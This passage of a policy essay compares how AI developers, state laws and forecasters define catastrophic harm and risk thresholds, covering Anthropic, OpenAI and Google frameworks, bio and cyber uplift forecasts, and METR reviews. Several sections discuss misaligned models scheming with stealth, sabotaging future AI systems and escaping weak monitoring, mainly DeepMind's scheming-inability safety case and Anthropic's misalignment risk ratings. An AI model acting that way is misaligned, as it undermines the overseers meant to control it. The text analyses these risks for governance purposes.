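- **Pass mark:** if the model completes 20 of them, the company strengthens its safeguards.

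Suppose the company raises its harm threshold to $100 billion. The threat model should change, because closing dozens of hospitals for a week would no longer do enough damage, and the capability threshold might rise too. But the evaluators would probably keep the same 40 exercises, and they have no formula for how far to move the pass mark. If they left it at 20, raising the harm threshold a hundredfold would not change how the company treated the model.

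The forum concedes that developers have no shared numerical definition of severity. It gives "tens of billions of dollars" as an example of large-scale economic damage, about a tenth of the "hundreds of billions" in the Preparedness Framework of OpenAI, a forum member.

This chain is better at ruling out harm than at predicting it. Google defines its critical capability levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable paths. A model below every level shouldn't be able to contribute much to such harm, so Google deems its risk acceptable. A model above one level might still do no harm, for example because few people want to misuse it or because safeguards stop those who try. OpenAI similarly notes that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. When OpenAI couldn't rule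 this out, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed the threshold.

Ruling out harm this way requires complete threat models and tests that measure the right abilities. The research group Epoch AI finds in *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk* that outsiders know very little about the quality of most companies' biological tests, because the methods and results are often opaque. It adds that existing tests arguably miss important physical obstacles to making a weapon. Measuring those obstacles would probably take trials that compare people doing laboratory work with and without a model's help.

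The result also depends on the baseline the model is compared with. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a model with the best models of 2023. OpenAI's baseline for help to novices is the tools available in 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. A model as helpful as the best models of 2023 would show no uplift against Anthropic's baseline but might show some against the other two. Other developers compare their models with whatever is publicly available now. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep", in which each new model adds too little to cross a threshold but many models together add a lot.

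### Where the size of the harm drops out

Some published capability thresholds still include the size of the harm they are meant to prevent, while others describe only an ability.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Size of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace scarce experts for a well-funded team | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | "Catastrophic damages" |
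| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | None |
| Google, weapons of mass destruction | Help actors with low to medium resources | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Google, automated research | Do the work of any of its AI research teams at similar cost | None |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, tier 2 | Help novices create known threats | None |
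| OpenAI, cyber offence, tier 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | None |

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has the clearest measure of size, but Anthropic changed it in 2026. In April, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) referred to weapons that could do damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, lowered the threshold to consequences comparable to the pandemic's. A weapon that might kill 7 million people, roughly the pandemic's official toll, would probably not have met the threshold in April but would now.

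The same revision raised the capability threshold. The April version required a model to "significantly help" a team of moderate means with expert support. The current version requires it to "functionally substitute for" expertise that the team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model that halved a team's work without replacing the specialist might have met the April condition but would not meet the current one. Anthropic explained only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". Because the harm threshold fell while the capability threshold rose, it isn't obvious which version a model would meet first. The capability threshold probably matters more, since evaluators can at least test for the capability. It is hard to imagine a test that could distinguish a weapon able to kill 7 million people from one able to kill 30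 million.

Google's framework refers to the scale of harm but gives no figure. To reach the critical level for weapons of mass destruction, a model must give an actor uplift "in reference scenarios" that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale. Google may define "severe" through these scenarios, but the framework doesn't describe them.

Google also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to signal that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google may change the threshold. That is sensible if the test was too easy, but it means the threshold can change after a model has reached it, even if the harm Google is trying to prevent stays the same.

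OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets the harm threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion, then divides models into tiers that describe their abilities but don't specify how much harm they could cause. The highest biological tier comes closest to doing so, since it refers to a novel threat comparable to the agents in the most dangerous class of a US government list. OpenAI returns to the amount of harm at the end of the process, when it considers "the scale and probability of harm" in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It says it estimates the severity and probability of most of these risks, but the framework doesn't include the estimates.

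Leaving out the death toll is defensible. The same pathogen in the same hands might kill ten people or ten thousand, depending on how quickly doctors noticed the outbreak, and the model's contribution would be identical. A separate capability threshold for each death toll would therefore suggest more precision than anyone has. But without a death toll, nobody can use the harm threshold to check whether the test is strict enough.

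Describing abilities precisely hasn't solved the problem either. Anthropic's threshold for automated research uses unusually specific numbers, such as a doubling in the pace of AI progress, but the company revised it in April and July 2026. It now says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### A forecast that links a test score to deaths

Few studies connect a particular test result to a number of deaths. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Of the experts, 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

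The question covers any human-caused epidemic, whether or not AI played a part, so nobody would have to settle whether a model had caused the outbreak or only contributed to it. AI's estimated effect is the difference between two forecasts, one without conditions and one that assumes a model has achieved a given test result by early 2026. The participants considered thirteen such assumptions about what AI could do.

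The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The median estimate was 1.5%, or about one every 67 years, if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. Even if each epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people, the increase would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

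Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that score until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. AI had probably also met a second condition in the study, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

The experts' estimate of the risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now. Someone who expected the result in the 2030s might have raised their forecast because they took an early success as a sign that AI was improving quickly in every respect. The score alone may justify a smaller increase.

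Experts gave 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, but 1.5% if it did well on a test about troubleshooting. This also looks slightly odd, because making a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than answering questions about experiments is. Some experts may have thought the test showed how much AI could help skilled people, who might make something worse than influenza, or the difference may just be noise.

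The estimate fell most of the way back, from 1.25% to 0.4%, if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A model's score can therefore stay the same while the estimated risk falls by two-thirds, which is a good reason not to treat a capability threshold as a measure of risk.

In mid-2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters predicted that this likelihood would double if a future trial found a fivefold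 uplift. They expected risk to rise much less than skill, presumably because most people who gained the skill would never try to cause an epidemic.

The threshold of 100,000 deaths falls in the wide gap between the figures in laws and company documents and those in surveys about catastrophe. By the nesting test, the study's estimates set a minimum for the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 50 people and a maximum for one as deadly as Covid-19. They don't show how far below the maximum the chance of the deadlier epidemic is, so they are of limited help in applying Anthropic's threshold.

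### Turning scores into expected deaths and dollars

Researchers use quantitative risk models to estimate each step between a test result and a harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents one for epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups. It combines estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how many would be stopped, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic and how many people would die.

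Righetti then assumed that a controlled trial would find that AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that an expert panel would judge AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. In that case, without further safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The 14,000 figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was an increase from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000. This work isn't fully independent of the survey by Williams and colleagues, since Righetti worked on both.

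Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. They would meet its threshold of "thousands" of deaths, but $100 billion is arguably too little to meet its monetary threshold of "hundreds of billions". The total also depends on the value of a life and the number of deaths. Righetti's figures imply about $8 million per death. At the US health department's $14.1 million, the total for 12,000 deaths would be about $170 billion. At Righetti's rate, the total for the reviewers' 6,000 additional deaths would be about $50 billion.

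A deeper problem is that OpenAI's definition describes the size of a harm, while Righetti's figure multiplies size by probability. The model's central estimate is that if an attack caused an epidemic, the epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. That is far above OpenAI's threshold, with or without help from AI. AI mainly changes the probability, for which OpenAI's definition has no figure. Righetti asks whether the additional expected deaths reach the thousands, which in effect adds the risk acceptance criterion that OpenAI left out.

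The non-profit SaferAI wants companies to set thresholds for risk itself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that current frameworks set thresholds only for abilities, which are a source of risk and not a measure of it. It cites American aviation rules, which require that failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The paper aims to support claims about AI such as "we can be 90% confident" that a model with a certain score would lead to more than $1 billion in expected damage a year.

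In a companion study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable institutions. For each one, they calculated:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $2 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers to 150 and the success rate to 10%, the expected loss triples to $300 million, although each successful attack still costs $2 million.

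The researchers estimated AI's effect on each factor by asking how a model could help attackers if it could solve particular tasks from two sets of hacking tests. The best models of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Models able to solve even the hardest of the selected tasks raised them much further. AI models have improved a lot since October 2025, so the higher estimates may now be more relevant.

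Both sets of estimates are fragile. Nine human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because each scenario required 50 estimates per expert. For the rest, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. For the ransomware scenario, which both assessed, the humans expected a much larger rise in risk than the model estimated, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. In two scenarios, the model's answers implied that AI would reduce the risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's assumption that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges being narrower than those in the baseline data. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

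Even accurate numbers of this kind would not show whether a model had met California's definition. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from one attack or from a thousand attacks that cost $1 million each. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so it would exclude the thousand attacks even if they were certain to happen. To apply the law's threshold, a risk model would have to estimate the probability that a single attack causes more than $1 billion in damage.

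A company could use such models to choose a pass mark. It would decide how much expected loss to accept, then find the score at which the model predicts that loss. If a critic objected to the pass mark, the company could show which estimate it came from, and the critic could argue for a different estimate.

### A safety case without a definition of severe harm

An external review published in April 2026 shows what can happen when a company argues that its model can't cause severe harm but doesn't say how much harm counts as severe. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that a model with goals its developers didn't intend could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both, so DeepMind concluded that it couldn't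 cause severe harm this way.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's safety case and found that it never defined "severe harm" (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). In a separate paper from April 2025, DeepMind described severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" but deliberately set no exact threshold.

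DeepMind did give a reason. It considered a self-driving car crash clearly not severe in this sense, because fatal crashes happen regularly with human drivers, and the permanent destruction of humanity clearly severe. Whether a harm between these extremes is severe, it said, "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but "the purview of society", which should be guided by its own tolerance for risk and understanding of harm.

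This is partly right, since a company that profits from a model shouldn't be the only judge of how many deaths are tolerable. But Barrett and colleagues reply that until society reaches a consensus, DeepMind must at least state what scale of harm its argument covers. Its evaluators also have to decide which test results are alarming, so leaving the threshold unstated doesn't avoid the decision. California and New York have since each written a numerical threshold into law, so society has given a partial answer.

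The reviewers set their own threshold so that they could continue, counting as severe any single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. They drew on New York's RAISE Act and on a scale that the UK's National Protective Security Authority uses, in which 101 to 1,000 deaths is one of several bands. Their appendix gives the death threshold as more than 100, without the upper limit of 1,000, which read literally would exclude an incident with 5,000 deaths.

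Using that threshold, they looked for cases where people had caused severe harm without stealth. Their main example is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The people responsible hid nothing, but ordinary checks failed to catch the error. If an honest mistake can do that much damage, a misaligned AI system with the same access might not need exceptional stealth to do as much.

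Barrett and colleagues put the losses in Britain alone at "$2 billion or more", but the headline of the article they cite gives "up to £2.3bn", which is the top of an estimate, not a minimum. Worldwide losses would be higher, so the outage very probably still exceeds $1 billion. In their second example, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes in 2012. The firm lost over $460 million, less than half the reviewers' own threshold.

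Whether the CrowdStrike outage counts as an example of severe harm also depends on the threshold. It arguably doesn't meet DeepMind's description, because most of the computers were working again within about a week and few people would say that the outage significantly harmed humanity. DeepMind could therefore accept every fact about the outage and still maintain that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. But there is little evidence for that claim at this much higher threshold. DeepMind relied on the observation that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies, but the reviewers point out that AI systems can act faster than employees and produce more work than people can realistically check.

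The missing definition also makes it hard to decide how strong the evidence from tests needs to be. The reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that the model lacked the abilities the tests measured, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Weak evidence might be enough for a model that could at worst cause a few million dollars in losses, but engineers in industries such as aviation would demand much stronger evidence for one that could cause thousands of deaths. DeepMind had set no numerical target for reducing the risk, so the reviewers had no agreed standard for judging whether its tests were sufficient.

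## Whether commitments under different definitions are compatible

Developers, including Google DeepMind, typically set no numerical target for risk. They promise to keep catastrophic risk "low" or "acceptable", or to "sufficiently minimize" it, without giving a probability. This makes it hard to tell whether two companies have promised the same thing, or whether either has kept its promise.

### Severity without a limit

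A commitment to limit risk needs both a severity and a risk acceptance criterion. A company that promised to keep the yearly chance of an incident with more than 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10,000 would give both. Most frontier safety frameworks give only the severity or neither.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in established risk management, an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk it will accept, then analyses the risk and compares the result with that criterion. If a company sets the criterion after seeing a model's test results, it can always choose one that the model meets.

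Because 1% is a small number, a developer could describe a 1% yearly risk as "low" whether the model might cause an accident that kills 60 people or cause human extinction. The accident risk amounts to 0.6 expected deaths a year, and the extinction risk to more than 80 million. If the extinction risk continued for 50 years, the chance of extinction would reach about 40%. People accept risks like the accident risk from many useful technologies, but almost nobody would knowingly accept the extinction risk.

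A relative standard doesn't solve the problem, because an increase in risk can be measured as a ratio or a difference. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it doesn't specify which kind of increase would be significant. If the yearly chance of an attack rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, an attack becomes ten times as likely. If the chance rises from 10% to 11%, an attack becomes only 1.1 times as likely, but the added risk is over 1,000 times as large as in the first case.

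### When a company can keep both promises

Limits on risk rarely contradict each other. A company could promise to keep the yearly chance of 50 deaths below 1 in 1,000 and the yearly chance of a million deaths below 1 in 100,000, then take whatever precautions the more demanding promise required. By the nesting test, meeting the first promise also keeps the chance of a million deaths below 1 in 1,000, but it doesn't guarantee a chance below 1 in 100,000, so the company needs both promises. Without numbers, nobody could work out whether one promise made the other unnecessary.

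Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore each have two definitions of catastrophic harm without contradicting themselves, as long as they apply each definition only to the duties in its own document. But a conclusion reached under one document may not hold under the other. In September, OpenAI concluded that its protections for Astra sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, which its Preparedness Framework defines as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That conclusion doesn't show that a cyberattack with 60 deaths is unlikely, though OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers such an attack. Because OpenAI uses the same tests and safeguards for both documents, someone could easily reuse the conclusion without noticing that the threshold had changed.

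Anthropic's two documents also cover different risks. The February 2026 rewrite of its voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest it may no longer expect these risks to lead to catastrophic harm. Its compliance framework for SB 53 still covers them. Anthropic could therefore correctly report low risk from every threat in its voluntary policy even if it expected a deadly cyberattack.

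Some commitments require a company to compare its own definition with a competitor's. Several of Anthropic's commitments depend on what competitors do. One applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a "highly capable" model (one past Anthropic's threshold for automated research) can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay its own models until it could.

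To apply this, Anthropic would have to judge arguments that rivals wrote for their own purposes. OpenAI might show that it had contained the risk of thousands of deaths from biological weapons, and Google might show that it had contained "severe" harm of an unstated size. Neither argument would necessarily cover the sabotage of future AI systems, which Anthropic counts as a catastrophic threat. The rivals' arguments only need to be "in the spirit of" Anthropic's recommendations, which leaves much to judgement. Anthropic also expects to often lack the information to tell whether such commitments apply.

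### What "catastrophic risk is low" asserts

SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

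"Catastrophic risk" is a defined term in the law, so the ban presumably uses the legal meaning even if the speaker meant something else. Suppose a company privately estimates a 5% yearly chance that its model will carry out an unsupervised cyberattack that kills more than 50 people. It also estimates a 0.1% chance that such an attack will kill thousands, and a 0.001% chance that the model will threaten civilisation. Its chief executive then tells a journalist that catastrophic risk from the model is low.

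| Meaning of the words | Relevant estimate | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's catastrophic risk | 5% | Doubtful |
| "Severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 0.1% | Arguably |
| Catastrophic risk in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 0.001% | Yes, in the ordinary sense of "low" |

The chief executive might sincerely mean the third of these and still mislead people who know only the legal definition. A written explanation would help. Unlike an interview, Anthropic's policy has a footnote that gives the policy's own definition and refers readers elsewhere for the statutory one, which should make it easier to defend a statement there as reasonable.

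Describing a catastrophic risk as "low" is also slightly odd under SB 53, because the law counts only "foreseeable and material" risks as catastrophic. If the probability were low enough to make the risk immaterial, the risk would not meet the definition. A careful developer would state the probability of the event instead of calling the risk low.

Misunderstanding can happen in the other direction too. A company that reports a "catastrophic risk" to California may be describing an attack that could seriously injure 51 people. Someone who knew the term from Anthropic's voluntary policy could take this as a warning about the end of civilisation.

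Confusion is most likely when a company reports on the same models both voluntarily and to comply with the law. Williams and Freund note that the information in Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports looks broadly consistent with what SB 53 requires in regular summaries for the state. The company could sensibly reuse the evidence, but it would have to reach a separate conclusion under the legal definition.

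### Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses overall risk and explains whether the benefits of its models justify it. It published the second on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings, where an AI system with extensive access might act on goals its developers did not intend, rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for risk from automated research stayed at "low".

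None of these ratings refers to a number of deaths. In the policy behind the report, the misalignment threat is sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A forecast based on the rating therefore has to separate the chance of sabotage from the chance of catastrophe. For example, if sabotage had a 1% chance of happening and would raise the odds of catastrophe by ten percentage points, it would add 0.1 percentage points to the overall risk.

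Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses words to express probability in the headings of its main argument. It describes models as "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. It rates unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists. Other headings describe expected harm as "low", and one describes catastrophic harm from customers' use of the models as unlikely "compared with internal usage", which doesn't indicate how likely either is.

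Reasonable readers could attach very different numbers to these words. As a simplified example, suppose catastrophe requires hidden misalignment, strong covert capabilities and a failure of safeguards. One reader might put the chances at 5%, 25% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5%. Another might put them at 1%, 10% and 30%, which multiply to 0.03%, about 17 times lower.

This is an old problem in intelligence work. In 1951, American analysts all agreed to a sentence calling an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

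Changes in Anthropic's ratings are hard to interpret for the same reason. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". When Anthropic later raised the rating to "low" in August, it added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Readers can't tell from these ratings whether the estimated probability doubled, rose tenfold or hardly changed.

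The August report also revised an earlier verdict on chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months in contractors' conversations. Anthropic had not noticed this when it made its earlier assessment. A risk rating can therefore be wrong because a company is mistaken about its safeguards, even if it has judged the model's abilities correctly. If a developer made the same kind of mistake in a statement that SB 53 covers, it would be protected only if its belief was reasonable as well as held in good faith.

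### What METR accepted and doubted

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment rating in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

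The reason for a rating affects how long it stays valid. If a model is safe because it can't carry out serious sabotage, the next model may not be safe. A rating that depended on good monitoring or reliable alignment might still hold as ability increases, but METR had doubts about both. Its agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and offers little reassurance about later ones.

METR and Anthropic may not have agreed on the probability. If Anthropic thought the risk was 0.1% and METR thought it was 2%, both could have called it low. If Anthropic had published a figure or a range, METR could have said whether its own estimate was higher, and by how much.

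Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

METR had questioned Anthropic's evidence before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how likely Anthropic's alignment tests were to detect a problem. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support a rating of "very low" for automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. By August, commentators described "low" as the existing rating, so the review may have led Anthropic to change it.

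METR reviewed the risks from automated research again in November, with much more access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent, because a model can have a worrying ability without being likely to cause a catastrophe. But agreement about risk doesn't settle what a company must do, because some of its duties depend on capability thresholds. A company and its reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed those thresholds even when they use the same word for the risk.

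### Absolute and marginal risk

A commitment can change a great deal while its severity threshold stays the same, for example if it switches from limiting absolute risk to limiting marginal risk. Absolute risk is the risk that remains from a company's models after its safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk those models add to the danger that rival models pose anyway.

Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people is 1% without AI. One poorly protected model raises it to 3%, and each similar model after that adds 0.2 percentage points, because most would-be attackers already have the help they need. With five such models, the chance is 3.8%. If any one company withdrew its model, the chance would fall only to 3.6%, so each company could truthfully describe its marginal contribution as 0.2 points. These five contributions add up to 1 point, but together the models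 have added 2.8 points, which leaves 1.8 points that no company's marginal analysis accounts for.

A promise to add no more than one point of risk would therefore rule out all five models if each company compared its own with a world without AI, but allow all five if each compared its own with a world that contained the other four. The threshold of 1,000 deaths would be the same in both cases.

In February 2026, Anthropic moved partly from absolute towards marginal risk. It had earlier described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". It now argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic has kept some unconditional commitments, such as maintaining its existing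 protections against chemical and biological misuse, but its most demanding measures are now recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's old promise had an escape clause from its first version in 2023, according to Williams and Freund. That version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the clause to cover a rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under a similar clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own protections if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than that developer and judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully increase.

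Anthropic has also limited how it can use marginal risk. It must report the absolute risk from its models and acknowledge when that risk is significant. If it decides to proceed partly because its own contribution is small, while risk across the industry is high, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to promote regulation. If the decision relies heavily on the marginal argument, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The company can still accept a high absolute risk under these rules, although they make that risk harder to hide.

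Critics therefore worry that no document now contains a firm promise to stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an exchange between Nathan Calvin of Encode and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objected that the new policy had dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and that the compliance framework had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, tying each duty to its own document doesn't help much with internal models, because neither document would require Anthropic to stop using one.

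Williams and Freund began with similar concerns but came to view the change more favourably. They think Anthropic probably would not have paused under the old policy, and that admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise it would not follow. They also warn that if Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk in a report while justifying a release, this will attract less attention than breaking a promise to pause would have.

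### Why companies avoid probabilities

The most serious reason for leaving out numbers is that nobody knows how to calculate them reliably. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it wrote that evaluation science wasn't mature enough for it to predict how large a safety margin it needed between a model and a capability threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, largely agrees about the state of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught the models to do well on those tests.

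But Cotra takes this as a reason for companies to publish more of their evidence. Companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can verify or falsify, so auditors have little to check. Publishing a probability wouldn't be enough to fix this, since a company could invent one. But it would show how much risk the company believed it was taking, which critics could compare with the evidence.

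A numerical limit could also give companies a reason to distort their estimates. Williams and Freund describe a similar problem with Anthropic's old policy, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a capability threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. If a company had to stop at a 1% risk, its staff would be under pressure to estimate 0.9%. But the same pressure exists when they choose between "low" and "moderate", and those ratings are easier to distort because no calculation has to support them.

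Numbers can also look more certain than they are. Righetti's estimate of deaths from AI-assisted epidemics had a very wide range, and a journalist might quote only the central figure. Estimates for misalignment would probably be even less certain, because there are no past catastrophes to count. Even a wide range would be informative. If Anthropic had put the risk between 0.01% and 5%, readers would have known that it had not ruled out a 1 in 20 chance, which they can't learn from the word "low".

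Difficulty doesn't fully explain OpenAI's silence in any case, since the company says it already makes such estimates for its Frontier Governance Framework.

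## Writing thresholds that can be compared

Even if OpenAI published its estimates, outsiders would need to know which harms each one covered before they could compare it with anyone else's. There are four main ways to make such comparisons easier. Everyone could adopt the same number, or each document could map its own term to a shared ladder of severity levels. Forecasters and companies could publish a full exceedance curve, which gives the probability of harm at least as large as any given size. Or somebody could publish a conversion table without changing the definitions.

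### Four ways to align definitions

American legislators are proposing nearly the same thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all current US bills set their thresholds at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. This similarity helps companies that operate in several states, but no single number could suit both a state law and a forecast of extinction. Measures can also share the same numbers but differ in their definitions, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do.

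With a ladder, each document keeps its own term and adds a level. A Californian report might refer to "catastrophic risk (Level 1)" and a forecast to "catastrophe (Level 5)", and few readers would confuse the two. But somebody has to choose the boundaries and decide how many dollars belong on the same level as a death. More levels would make a ladder more precise but harder to use. Saeri and colleagues knew their scale had a gap between severe and catastrophic financial loss, but decided that a sixth level would burden the experts more than it would improve their answers.

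An exceedance curve is the most informative option because readers can look up any threshold on it, including ones nobody had considered when it was drawn. But it needs far more estimates than most forecasters or companies have, and filling the gaps with a formula can produce nonsense, as it did with the tournament's medians. A law would still have to pick one point on the curve.

A university could publish a conversion table soon, without anyone's consent. The table would go out of date quickly, since xAI alone changed its definition twice in less than a year. It would also convert only the sizes of harms, not their probabilities.

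The ladder of harm levels looks like the best basis for comparison. Anyone able to estimate the probability that harm will exceed a given level could report it for each level. That would give a few points on the exceedance curve without requiring anyone to make up the rest.

### Scales and limits in other fields

The UK Government already scores unlike risks, such as pandemics and power cuts, on the same scale of impact in its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. In the 2025 edition, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an event was catastrophic if it caused more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the limits of a "moderate" event as 200 deaths, 400 casualties and hundreds of millions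 of pounds. There is one level between moderate and catastrophic, so each step up is about fivefold in deaths and tenfold in money.

Effects on essential services count too, along with deaths and money. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials raised the rating for water infrastructure failure to catastrophic because new analysis showed much worse effects on essential services.

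The register scores likelihood separately. Here too, numbers are safer than words, because the guide labels a 5–25% likelihood "High" while Infosecurity Magazine describes the same range as "highly unlikely".

Britain's National Protective Security Authority also uses bands, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* drew on its band of 101 to 1,000 deaths. The US disaster agency FEMA defines a catastrophic incident in words instead of numbers. Its definition, quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, requires "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption".

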